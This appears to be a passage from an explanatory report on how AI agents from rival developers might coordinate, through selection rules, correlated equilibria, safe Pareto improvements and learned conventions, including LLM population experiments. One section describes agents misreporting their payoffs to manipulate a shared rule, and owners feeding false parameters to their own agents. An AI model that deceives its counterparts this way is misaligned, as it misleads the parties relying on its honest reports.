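Some classes of games need only a much simpler rule, or none. If all agents receive the same payoff, they can find the highest payoff in the table and break ties with a shared ranking such as Boutilier's. In two-player games where one agent's gain is always the other's loss, the agents need no selection rule, because strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium together.

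Potential games are a broader class. In these games, each outcome has a score, called the potential. When one agent changes its action alone, the score changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff, so the outcome with the highest score is always an equilibrium. The crate game is a potential game. Give "both crate" a score of 0. If one robot leaves for the parcels, its payoff falls from 4 to 3, so the score falls to −1. If the other robot follows, its payoff rises from 0 to 2, so the score rises to 1. Selecting the outcome with the highest score therefore gives "both parcels", which differs from the 1988 theory's choice.

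Drivers choosing routes on shared roads also play a potential game. With thousands of vehicles, the full table is too large to search, so developers might prefer to start from a fixed assignment and let vehicles improve their routes in turn until none can do better. Each improvement raises the score, so the process must stop. But Goldberg and colleagues note that finding the equilibrium this process reaches from a given start is also PSPACE-complete in general.

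**Limiting logit equilibrium.** Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a rule that works for games of any kind. Each player chooses action *a* with probability

exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff against the others' strategies and the sum runs over all the player's actions *b*. When λ is 0, players choose completely at random. As λ grows, they make fewer mistakes. In almost all games, a single path leads from random choice to one Nash equilibrium, which is the rule's answer.

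This rule needs no prior, but it has the usual problem with symmetry, so each robot in the corridor stays at equal odds for every value of λ. In the crate game, it selects "both parcels", because parcels are the better choice against a partner who picks at random. Herings and Peeters point out that the selected equilibrium can also depend on the scale of the payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, the rule normally selects the mixed equilibrium, but if the first agent's developer doubles all of that agent's payoffs, the agent responds more sharply to payoff differences and the path leads to A, its favourite. A standard would therefore have to put all agents' payoffs on a common scale first. The rule is easier to program than the complete 1988 procedure, but nobody has shown that it is faster in the worst case. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that path-following methods in general are PSPACE-complete.

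Computing an equilibrium is much easier if a shared signal can recommend an action to each agent. In a correlated equilibrium, the signal draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution, and no agent gains by disobeying its recommendation. The distributions that satisfy this condition form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them also satisfies it.

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, use this property to select the most evenly spread distribution in the set. Exactly one distribution qualifies, whether spread is measured by entropy or by the Gini measure, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Choosing the highest total payoff is not enough to select a single distribution, since several may tie. They favour the Gini measure over entropy because it is easier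 to compute.

The most evenly spread distribution in the corridor gives each of the four outcomes a probability of ¼, so the robots still collide half the time. Marris and colleagues also define a version that first maximizes the payoff an agent would lose by disobeying. In the corridor, it gives "both left" and "both right" a probability of ½ each, which prevents every collision. Developers could get the same result by choosing the most evenly spread of the distributions with the highest total payoff.

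This method also deals with the missing proof, because the solver can return, along with its answer, numbers that anyone can use to confirm by simple arithmetic that no permitted distribution is more evenly spread. Small errors also matter less. Suppose the two robots in the corridor use the same random number between 0 and 1 to choose an outcome, but one robot's solver puts the boundary between left and right at 0.5000 and the other's puts it at 0.5001. They will disagree about once in 10,000 meetings. The amount of computation still grows with the number of outcomes, and twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million possible outcomes.

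For games too large to write out as a table, Marris and colleagues propose a training method. It starts with a few policies, tests them against one another, and enters the scores in a small table. It then selects a correlated equilibrium of that table, trains new policies to do well against it, and repeats. They prove that this converges to an equilibrium of the full game. But training is partly random, so two firms that run the method separately may get different policies.

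A developer could instead train a neural network to read a payoff table and output strategies directly, which would take the same short time for every table of a given size. However, every selection rule for Nash equilibria must change its selection abruptly at some payoffs, while a standard network's output changes gradually. Near the point where the rule switches from the crate to the parcels, the network would give each robot intermediate probabilities of choosing each task, so the robots would often choose different tasks even if they ran identical copies of the network.

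The rules also differ in what agents need to share:

| Rule | Does it give one answer? | What agents must share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest common payoff | Yes, if a ranking breaks ties | The ranking |
| Highest potential | Yes, if a ranking breaks ties | The ranking |
| Limiting logit equilibrium | In almost all games | Payoff scale, solver version and arithmetic |
| Most evenly spread correlated equilibrium | Always | The measure of spread and a random signal |
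| Trained network | For one fixed set of weights | The weights and arithmetic |

### A public reference solver

Developers could avoid many of these disagreements by using one public program that settles every detail a mathematical definition leaves open, such as the step size and the order in which it examines tied actions. Each developer could run its own copy, or write a compatible program and test it against a published list of games and answers.

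If a bug made the program return the wrong equilibrium for some game, agents would still coordinate as long as they all made the same mistake. Fixing the bug in only some of them would cause miscoordination. All agents would therefore need to switch to each new release on the same date, and an agent that missed the update would need a way to find out.

A central server would remove the problem of mixed versions, since every agent would get its equilibrium from the same machine. But an outage would leave every fleet without equilibria at once, and an attacker who controlled the server could send different ones to two approaching vehicles. Each vehicle could verify that it had received an equilibrium, but not that the other had received the same one.

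For a fixed family of small games, developers could compute the answers in advance and store them on each agent. A table with one strategy for each of Manning and Horton's 883,320 games would need less than 150 megabytes, even with 21 probabilities per game in double precision. A robot could then look up its answer without a network connection, and it would spend its three seconds recognising which game it was in.

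## Whether developers would adopt the rule and keep to it

Developers may disagree about which selection rule to adopt. If they all adopt the same one, compliance looks like the easiest of the five conditions to meet, because the rule always returns an equilibrium, so no agent gains by departing from it while the others follow it.

### Choosing a rule is also a game

Suppose two firms' agents play the battle of the sexes a hundred times, with the first firm's agent always in the first seat. If one firm adopts a proposed rule that always selects A and the other adopts one that always selects B, their agents go to different places every time.

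| | Second firm: rule A | Second firm: rule B |
|---|---|---|
| First firm: rule A | 300, 100 | 0, 0 |
| First firm: rule B | 0, 0 | 100, 300 |

The choice of rule is itself a battle of the sexes, with the payoffs multiplied by a hundred. Both firms would rather share either rule than adopt different ones, but each prefers the rule that favours its own agents.

A developer may oppose adopting a rule but still do best by obeying it once others do. In the tunnel, a firm whose vehicles always have to wait would vote against the rule, because it would lose less if both sides randomised. But once the other firm's vehicles follow the rule and always go, the first firm's vehicles lose 1 by waiting and 10 by going, so they wait.

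The timing of the choice also matters, as Torges explains in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research organisation. If one developer chooses first and the other sees the choice, the second does best to match it. Developers in a close race choose at about the same time, so they may choose differently. If they release a series of versions, each may hold out, hoping the other will switch. In the example above, the second firm gets 2 more per meeting under rule B than under rule A, and loses 1 per meeting during a deadlock. It would therefore accept up to two hundred failed meetings for every hundred it later played under rule B. The first firm can make the same calculation about rule A.

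### Why intelligence does not settle the choice

In what Torges calls a mixed-motive coordination problem, players must settle on the same efficient outcome but prefer different ones. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Better reasoning can help players find the efficient outcomes, but not decide which one to choose. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, yet they came close to war. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding it.

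Even sufficiently capable agents might disagree on what is fair, because reasonable ideas of fairness can conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. If two agents both choose the first option, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. An agent that maximises the total payoff picks the first option, which gives 5 in total rather than 4. An agent that maximises the smaller payoff picks the second. An agent that maximises the product of the payoffs would toss a shared coin to choose between the options, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone.

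The 1988 rule selects a poor compromise in this game: the mixed equilibrium, in which the agents match in only four out of nine meetings. It does so because the products of deviation losses tie at 4, and halving the first agent's payoffs makes the game symmetric.

In a symmetric game, every impartial principle leads to a fair coin toss, if the agents can share one. Stastny and colleagues therefore concentrated on asymmetric games. They found that learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation often failed when separately trained agents used different criteria for a good outcome. Agents that could switch between principles cooperated significantly more. But a partner that expects an agent to accept any reasonable principle can exploit this flexibility by insisting on the one that favors itself. An agent that refuses to be exploited will sometimes fail to reach agreement.

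Human behaviour also suggests that separate upbringings can produce incompatible standards. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which average offers from students at Western universities were usually 42 to 48 percent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. A proposer used to offering a quarter and a responder who rejects anything much below half may both end up with nothing.

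Agents could use a further rule to choose between principles of fairness, but that rule would also favour one side. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Advanced systems might reason together until they found principles both sides could accept, but Torges sees no guarantee that training would produce systems inclined to do so.

### Why developers may find it easier

Developers may be better placed to agree than the systems they build, partly because they know less about which rule will favour them. Suppose neither firm knows whether its agents will usually occupy the first seat or the second. Each firm then expects an average of 200 per hundred meetings if both use the same rule, whichever it is, and nothing if their rules differ. The choice becomes a pure coordination game, which the firms can settle in a single conversation. They have a reason to agree early, because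 this advantage disappears once they have enough data to tell which rule favours them.

Developers can also create the expectations that make a rule work. An agent on its own may have no reason to expect its partners to follow rule A rather than rule B. But if every developer builds agents that follow rule A and expect others to do the same, their expectations will be correct.

Developers can agree on a rule for choosing equilibria without sharing their code or goals. This is one reply to the objection that developers able to coordinate this closely could instead deploy one jointly built agent. Torges thinks a joint system would be safer, since it would remove bargaining between systems, but suspects that developers would often find compatible systems easier to arrange. A joint project needs shared management, while an agreement on compatible features is largely self-enforcing, because a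 firm that breaks it loses the benefits of coordination.

### When only some agents follow the rule

A new standard will start with few users. Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's partners follow the rule, and the rest choose either action equally often. The probability that a partner takes the action the rule prescribes is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2.

In the battle of the sexes under rule A, this has to exceed the second agent's threshold of ¾, so its developer does better by complying only if *p* exceeds ½. In the corridor, any positive *p* is enough, because it makes the prescribed side slightly more common than the other. The same calculation gives the thresholds for the other games:

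| Game | Instruction | When complying is better |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Either robot: go left | *p* above 0 |
| Crate game | Either robot: go to the crate | *p* above ⅓ |
| Battle of the sexes | First agent: go to A | Always |
| Battle of the sexes | Second agent: go to A | *p* above ½ |
| Tunnel | Lower-ranked vehicle: wait | Always |
| Tunnel | Higher-ranked vehicle: go | *p* above ⅘ |

In the tunnel, the vehicle told to go needs more confidence in its partner than the vehicle told to wait. A crash is so harmful that a vehicle should go only if its partner is more than 90 percent likely to wait. For the vehicle told to go, that is true only when more than four-fifths of its partners follow the rule.

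The thresholds also depend on where first agents that ignore the rule go. If they always go to A because they prefer it, the second agent should go to A whatever the value of *p*. If they have learned to give way and always go to B, the second agent should comply only if *p* exceeds ¾.

Where the threshold is above zero, adoption can stall. When only 30 percent of first agents follow rule A, every developer of second agents does better by ignoring it. A group of developers large enough to pass the threshold could solve this by adopting the rule on the same day. A standard could also begin with games like the corridor, where the first adopter loses nothing and the second already benefits.

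Developers whose agents play both roles may be tempted to obey the rule only when it favours them. If they all do this in the battle of the sexes, the first agent goes to A and the second to B in every game.

### Misreporting payoffs

A firm can also follow the rule but have its agent misreport its payoffs to try to change the outcome. Suppose two agents in the battle of the sexes tell each other their payoffs and then apply the 1988 rule. If both are honest, A and B tie and each agent earns 0.75. If the second agent claims that B is worth 4 to it instead of 3, the rule selects B, and the second agent earns its true payoff of 3.

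The first agent can respond by claiming that A is worth 5. If the standard allows no claim above 10, both agents will claim 10 and A and B will tie again. The rule then returns the mixed equilibrium of the reported game, in which each agent goes to its favourite place ten times out of eleven. They meet only about 17 percent of the time and earn 0.33 each, less than half of what they would have earned by reporting honestly.

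Those strategies are not an equilibrium of the real game. The first agent would earn about 0.91 by always going to B, because its partner nearly always goes there. An agent that knows the reports are false therefore also has a reason to disobey the rule.

Putting every agent's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 would not prevent this, because the second agent could understate A's value instead of overstating B's. Observing the agents would not reveal the lie, since an agent that really valued B at 4 would also go to B. An auditor could check some payoffs against contracts or price lists, but much of what an outcome is worth to a firm is private.

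A firm may lie to its own agent, so certifying the agent's software is not enough. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied people who use automated learning agents in repeated interactions such as online auctions, and found that users generally have an incentive to give their agents false parameters. An agent can then mislead its partner even if it accurately reports what its owner told it.

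### Adding and removing options

Firms can also influence what the rule selects by changing the list of actions. They could list an action twice, as with the two routes to A, unless the standard merges identical actions. A real alternative is harder to rule out. In the earlier example of dividing a dollar, an outside offer of 36 cents raised a player's share by 10 cents, so a firm would pay up to 10 cents for an offer it never intends to accept. An inspector who asks to see the offer can catch an invented one, but not one the firm has bought for this purpose.

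Removing an option can be even more effective. Suppose a vehicle approaching the tunnel locks its controls so that it can only go. The game then has one equilibrium, in which the other vehicle waits, so every selection rule must select it. If both vehicles lock their controls, they crash.

Verification can make this tactic more powerful. If the second vehicle can confirm that the first is locked, it will wait, and the first vehicle gets what it wanted. If it can't, it has to judge whether the first vehicle is bluffing. Let *c* be the probability it assigns to the lock being real, and suppose that a bluffing vehicle would give way if the other went. The second vehicle expects

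−10*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 − 11*c*

from going and −1 from waiting, so it should wait only if *c* exceeds 2/11, or about 18 percent.

Now suppose the first firm believes other vehicles put *c* at 30 percent, so it locks its controls and expects them to wait. If the second vehicle actually puts *c* at 10 percent, that vehicle goes, and they crash. With a shared estimate that both knew about, the first firm would lock its controls only when the second vehicle was going to wait. Torges calls this mismatch in estimates the prior selection problem, because agents may start from different but equally reasonable beliefs (priors) about what their partners are hiding.

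Developers could deal with this by agreeing on a formula that calculates *c* from evidence both agents can see. Asking the agents for their estimates would not work, because the second vehicle would benefit from claiming to doubt the lock. Developers could also build vehicles that ignore locks and always follow the rule for the original game. Such a vehicle would lose 10 instead of 1 if it met a locked one, but a rival that knew it ignored locks would have no reason to lock its controls.

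Simple disobedience is the easiest problem to detect. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) distinguishes commitments that outsiders can check by watching what the players do from those that require insight into how an agent makes decisions. Courts and damage to reputation can enforce the first kind. If a vehicle goes when the rule tells it to wait, one recording can prove the breach, provided everyone agrees which game the vehicles were in. But one recording can't prove a breach of a rule that tells the vehicle to go with probability 0.1, unless the vehicle had to use a public random number.

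### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents may still fail to agree, and some researchers have looked for ways to reduce the damage. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have played. For example, two countries that would have fought over a territory could instruct their representatives to hold a lottery instead, in which each country has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war. They avoid the damage of fighting without first agreeing on who deserves the territory.

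*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this idea to comparing whole games. It is sometimes possible to show that one game gives better results than another without predicting which equilibrium the players will choose in either. In other cases, the comparison may depend on the equilibrium. For example, whether two people are better off playing chicken or taking five dollars each may depend on which equilibrium of chicken they would reach.

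*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies the idea to AI assistants that can read each other's source code. In its main example, two assistants try to arrange a meeting for their users, who meet only if the assistants choose the same slot.

| | Second assistant: slot 1 | Second assistant: slot 2 | Second assistant: slot 3 |
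|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First assistant: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First assistant: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Assistants that can read each other's code may still fail to agree. Suppose each user expects the other's assistant to demand its own favourite slot but give way to a program that never changes its demand. Each user's best reply is then to submit such a program. If both do, one assistant insists on slot 1, the other on slot 2, and the users don't meet.

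DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step, which works as follows:

1. Each program checks whether the other is also able to renegotiate.
2. Both work out what would happen if they followed their original, or default, instructions.
3. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their default instructions.

Here both programs could propose slot 3 as the replacement for any mismatch, which would give each user 1 instead of 0. Users provably never expect to lose by adding such a step, provided they are certain that others will not punish them for it. More exactly, they must be certain that any program that does not end up renegotiating with theirs will treat it as it would have treated its default version.

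The assistants still have to propose the same improvement, which could restart the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes that it would accept, depending on the other's program. If the two sets overlap, a shared function selects an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about what users believe, each user is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both users a minimum payoff. Each user's minimum is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for both users here.

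The first user can accept slot 3 without weakening its demand for slot 1. Both slots give the second user a payoff of 1, so the second user has no new reason to reject slot 1. If the first user also offered a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, the second user could expect a payoff of 2 from the toss, and might then refuse slot 1 and insist on the toss.

The battle of the sexes has the same minimum of 1 for each agent, but no third slot. To get exactly 1 each, the agents would have to use a shared random draw that sent both to A a quarter of the time, both to B a quarter of the time, and each to a different place the other half of the time. This is more than the 0.75 they each earn in the mixed equilibrium, but half what they would average by always tossing a shared coin to choose between A and B.

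In a longer version of the paper with the same title, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) prove that agents may end up with barely more than the minimum, however many rounds of renegotiation they have. If each expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both will make only tiny concessions until then.

This guarantee could also make a shared selection rule harder to adopt. Without the guarantee, the second firm in the battle of the sexes would accept rule A to avoid the mixed equilibrium. But if renegotiation already guarantees that firm as much as rule A does, the firm loses nothing by holding out for rule B.

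The method also depends on a shared standard, because both programs must use the same function to select from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that users have no reason to fight over the choice, since a user can get any result available under one function by changing the set of outcomes they accept under another. Each program must also be able to read the other's code exactly and recognise that it has the right structure, which is a harder requirement to meet. Rival firms may be unwilling to reveal their code, and a neural network's weights do not show its decision procedure in a form that another program can easily check.

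### Improvements without reading code

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this requirement by having the players first play a token game, in which they only announce actions. Before the token game starts, the players commit to real actions for each possible result. If the token game has the same strategic structure as the original but better payoffs, players should play it the same way and receive higher payoffs. Outsiders can check whether the players keep these commitments by watching their actions.

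*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) tests how often safe Pareto improvements exist. The researchers generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games without payments offered an improvement in 9 percent of the games. When players could also promise to pay each other, the figure rose to 46 percent, although in a third of all games the improvement could benefit only one player. Where several improvements exist, the players may again disagree about which to use.

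Neither kind of token game helps in the battle of the sexes. To preserve the structure of the game, the new payoffs must be a rescaled version of the old ones. The outcomes at A and B already give the highest possible total, so neither can improve for one agent without getting worse for the other. Each agent's payoffs of 3 and 1 must therefore stay the same. A rescaling that keeps two different payoffs the same keeps them all the same, so the payoff of 0 for a mismatch can't rise either.

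The agents can get around this by selling a bet to an outsider. They announce A or B as usual, but if their announcements differ, they both go to A anyway and pay the buyer the whole 4 they earn there. One agent compensates the other so that both end up with 0, as they would after a real mismatch, so their incentives when choosing an announcement don't change. A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium, with its 5/8 chance of a mismatch, should be willing to pay up to 2.5 for the bet. If the buyer pays the full 2.5 and the agents split it equally, each earns an average of 0.75 + 1.25 = 2, the same as from a fair coin toss.

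This works only if the agents can make binding promises and transfer money. They must also not commit to particular announcements before the sale, since they could use such commitments to make a mismatch more likely and raise the price. The buyer must not influence the announcements. A third party should keep the price secret until the agents have made their announcements, so that neither agent can use the price to guess what the other will do.

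## Conventions learned from experience

A selection rule has to be in place before the agents meet. Agents that meet repeatedly can instead settle on a way of playing as they go and keep to it because it has worked. Economists and philosophers call this way of playing a convention.

### What a convention is

David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises a convention in his sense as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Keeping left in corridors is a convention among some robots if the following are true, and are common knowledge among them:

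1. Every robot keeps left.
2. Every robot expects the others to keep left.
3. They all have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes.
4. Each prefers that everyone keep left, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Each would prefer that everyone keep right, provided that at least all but one did.

The fourth clause excludes some equilibria. Suppose northbound vehicles always go first through the tunnel and southbound ones always wait. A southbound vehicle does best to wait, but it would prefer the northbound one to break the pattern and wait too, because it would then lose nothing instead of 1. Robert Sugden argues that such patterns should also count as conventions, since they can emerge from repeated play. In his example, two people want the same object, and whoever already holds it fights for it while the other gives way. Rival firms' agents will often be in such situations,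 so the broader sense is more useful here. In this sense, a convention is a regular way of playing that each agent follows because it expects the others to.

A convention settles one recurring situation, and agents expect each other to follow it because of their shared history. Agents that share a selection rule need no such history for any game, because they can expect each other to follow the rule their developers adopted. That adoption is itself a convention among the developers, since another rule would have worked if everyone had chosen it.

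### Matching by trial and error

The simplest way for agents to form a convention is to choose at random until their choices match, then repeat whatever worked. With *n* equally good options, two agents match with probability 1/*n* in each round, so they need *n* rounds on average, counting the successful one. In the corridor, that is two rounds.

Agents that remember their failures can coordinate much faster. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies optimal play between partners who have identical preferences but are unsure how the other will respond to having several equilibria. In some of its examples, the players use precedents as focal points. Suppose two agents choose at random among ten options and see each other's choice after every round. If their first choices differ, those two options stand out because they have been tried. The agents can then choose at random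 between them and match half the time. The first round fails nine times in ten, and a failure adds two rounds on average, so the expected total is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 rounds.

Coordinating is easier with three options than with two, because a mismatch leaves exactly one option untried and both agents can choose it next to guarantee a match. They need 1 + ⅔, or about 1.7, rounds on average.

All this assumes that both agents draw the same lesson from a failure. An agent that moves to the untried option will fail to match a partner that is choosing between the two tried ones. Goyal and Janssen examine Haller and Crawford's work as part of the wider question of how far learning by perfectly rational agents can ensure coordination. The three-option game gives some reason for doubt, because an agent that knows its partner is rational still doesn't know which learning method the partner uses.

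Agents may also lose more from failed attempts while learning a convention than they gain from having it. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, proposed that agents track the state of their coordination mechanism as well as the state of the world, so that they can decide whether to engage with a coordination problem or avoid it. For example, if agents choose at random until their choices match, the mechanism's state records whether they have matched yet.

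Suppose two robots share a single payoff of 1 for passing in the corridor and −5 for a collision. Before each trip, one of them can send both by a wider route that is worth 0.5. If *N* trips remain and they have never matched, the wider route gives 0.5*N* in total. Trying the corridor once, and giving up if they collide, gives

½ · *N* + ½ · (−5 + 0.5(*N* − 1)) = 0.75*N* − 2.75.

The second figure is larger when *N* is above 11, so robots with fewer trips ahead of them should never start learning.

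Agents can form a convention even if they don't know the payoffs. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) tested pairs of agents that tried actions, kept a running estimate of what each one earned, and gradually came to favour the best. In a game with two options that paid 10 for a match and nothing for a mismatch, the pairs coordinated quickly, settling on each option in about half of the trials. Agents that tracked their partner's actions did only slightly better than agents that ignored their partner.

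The same learners could settle on a poor convention. In a second game, agents earned 10 each for matching on the first or third action and 2 each for matching on the second, but both received a penalty if one chose the first and the other the third. Every other combination earned nothing. While its partner is still exploring at random, an agent facing a penalty of 100 earns (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 on average from the first or third action, and ⅔ from the second. Both agents drift to the second action, and after that neither gains by switching alone. Claus and Boutilier found this outcome virtually certain with a penalty this large. A label-free selection rule could do no better, because the first and third actions are interchangeable, but agents using a rule with a shared ranking of actions would earn 10 every time.

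### Joining a group that already has a convention

A newcomer to an established population has an easier task, since it only has to find out what the others do. The obvious method is to copy them, but copying takes a great deal of data if the agent must learn the whole task that way. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined a little copying with self-play, which on its own produces arbitrary conventions like the private codes in Hanabi. Their agent practises in a simulator and tries to maximise

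expected reward + λ · Σ ln π(*a* | *s*).

The sum runs over a few recorded observations of the group, each consisting of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a member took in it. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the newcomer would take the same action, and λ sets how much the observations count. The first term trains the newcomer to play well, and the second trains it to play more like the group.

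In one test, ten simulated vehicles drove around a grid, earning 1 for each destination reached and losing 5 for each collision with another vehicle. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A vehicle trained in one kind of group did badly when moved to the other. Twenty observations, two for each vehicle, were enough to lead a newcomer to the group's convention, because they only had to show which of two conventions was in force. They were far too few to teach it to drive by copying alone.

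A second test had many more possible conventions. A speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. Assigning a different symbol to each landmark gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes. Agents trained separately communicated poorly when paired. Relatively few observations fixed this for newcomers in either role.

Observation can even lead agents to a better equilibrium than they would find unaided. In a grid version of the stag hunt, each plant gave a reward of 1, while a stag gave both agents 5 if they reached it together and nothing to an agent that came alone. Ordinary self-play did not lead to joint hunting in any run, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to train some agents with altered payoffs to create a group of hunters for newcomers to observe. Newcomers that saw a moderate amount of the hunters' recorded play often learned to hunt under the original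 payoffs, and earned more than agents that had trained together without recordings.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also analysed games in which following a convention becomes more attractive as partners follow it more closely. They proved that, in these games, starting from the observed actions can enlarge the set of initial strategies that lead to the group's convention and never shrinks it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) builds on this work and also aims to join one particular existing convention. The original method assumes that the group's behaviour is already a stable equilibrium, and its tests covered only agents with no incentive to deviate from cooperation. A newcomer from a rival firm might prefer a different convention from the one it observes.

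### Conventions among language models

Language models can pick up a convention without further training, from a record of past play in their instructions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether whole populations would do so. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each chose a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The instructions listed each agent's last five games but did not mention a wider population, and the researchers shuffled the list of letters every time so that no letter had a favoured position.

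Two agents choosing at random from ten letters, with equal odds for each, match one time in ten. But in populations of each of the four models tested, every agent came to give the same letter, and three of the four models reached this point by the fifteenth population-wide round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all several generations old by late 2026.

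In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful first choice 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 percent of the time. This works in a large group, where the next partner is usually a different agent. If two such agents played only each other and chose different letters in the first round, both would probably switch. At the measured rates, they would match in only about 5 percent of second rounds, compared with 50 percent for agents that chose at random.

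The populations also favoured some letters for reasons that tests of single agents did not reveal. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 first moves, which is not significantly different from an even split, but all 40 populations settled on M. The asymmetry appeared by the third game. Agents that had played M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M 85 percent of the time, whereas agents that had played Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations chose the more common letter in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time, so the evidence of bias in that model is weak.

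Such a bias helps copies of one model agree, because it breaks a tie that a rule that ignores labels would leave to chance. But in the ten-letter game the favoured letters differed between models, and every population in the study contained only one model. Agents from different firms might have incompatible biases when they first interact.

Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established convention. They started with populations that all used one letter and added agents that always gave the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

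| Model | Population | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure, so their tipping point was zero. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment in which the tipping point for people was about 25 percent of the group.

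Short memories help explain how a minority can change a convention. Suppose each ordinary agent follows the majority of its last five partners. With five committed agents among 24, about 7 percent of the ordinary agents will by chance have met the new letter at least three times in five games. They switch, which makes the new letter more common, and others follow. A firm that controlled a fifth of a market's agents might change a convention this way, deliberately or through a faulty update. Agents that apply a fixed selection rule don't learn from what they see, so no minority can shift them.

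### When a convention is enough

A convention avoids several difficulties of a selection rule. The simulated vehicles learned to keep to one side without anyone writing down the payoffs of a near-collision, so there was no payoff table for two developers to disagree about. Following a convention also takes little computation, because an agent that recognises the situation repeats what worked before.

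Conventions can use context that a payoff table leaves out. The vehicle that reaches the tunnel first could go first, as the holder keeps the object in Sugden's example. For this reason, Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf treat conventions as correlated equilibria. Drivers who stop at a red light, for example, are coordinating through a signal both can see.

But history helps only in situations that have come up before. Two robots that have learned a convention for corridors still lack one for tunnels, and agents that meet only once have no time to learn. If a collision is dangerous, even the single failure that two robots can expect in a new corridor may be too many.

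Trouble also arises when two populations with different conventions mix. Suppose one fleet keeps left, another keeps right, and robots meet at random. If the fleets are equally large, half of all meetings end in a collision. If one fleet makes up 90 percent of the robots, only 18 percent of meetings end in a collision, but robots in the small fleet collide in 90 percent of their meetings and those in the large fleet in 10 percent. The small fleet therefore has much more reason to change. When the fleets are equal, neither has more reason to change than the other, and if both adapt at once, they swap sides.

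An agent may not have considered that others could do things differently. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to Lewis's definition of convention with the example of an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only one possible. Burge held that they still follow a convention. A robot that has only met robots that keep left is in a similar position.

An established convention is also hard to improve. In a learning method called fictitious play, each agent counts its partner's past actions and makes the best reply to their frequencies. Suppose two robots have kept left 100 times, and building work then makes passing on the right worth 2 while passing on the left is still worth 1. A robot will switch only when it thinks its partner has more than a ⅓ chance of going right. If one robot moves to the right first, its partner will follow only after seeing it there 51 times,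 and they will collide each time. Developers using a selection rule would only have to update the payoffs in both robots.

### Training for a range of partners

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork ask how one agent should cooperate with unfamiliar teammates whose methods its developer does not control. A developer can assemble a varied set of partners and train the agent to do well against all of them. If partner π*ₖ* appears with probability *wₖ*, the agent looks for the strategy π that maximises

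Σ *wₖ* · J(π, π*ₖ*),

where J is the expected score as before. A selection rule needs every developer to do the same thing. In ad hoc teamwork, one developer can act alone, and the other agents need not play an equilibrium at all.

This helps little in a single meeting when conventions conflict. If half the partners keep left and half keep right, the robot successfully passes only half of them whatever it does. Lerer and Peysakhovich make the same point about training against a mixture of partners, which makes an agent more robust but does not resolve incompatible conventions.

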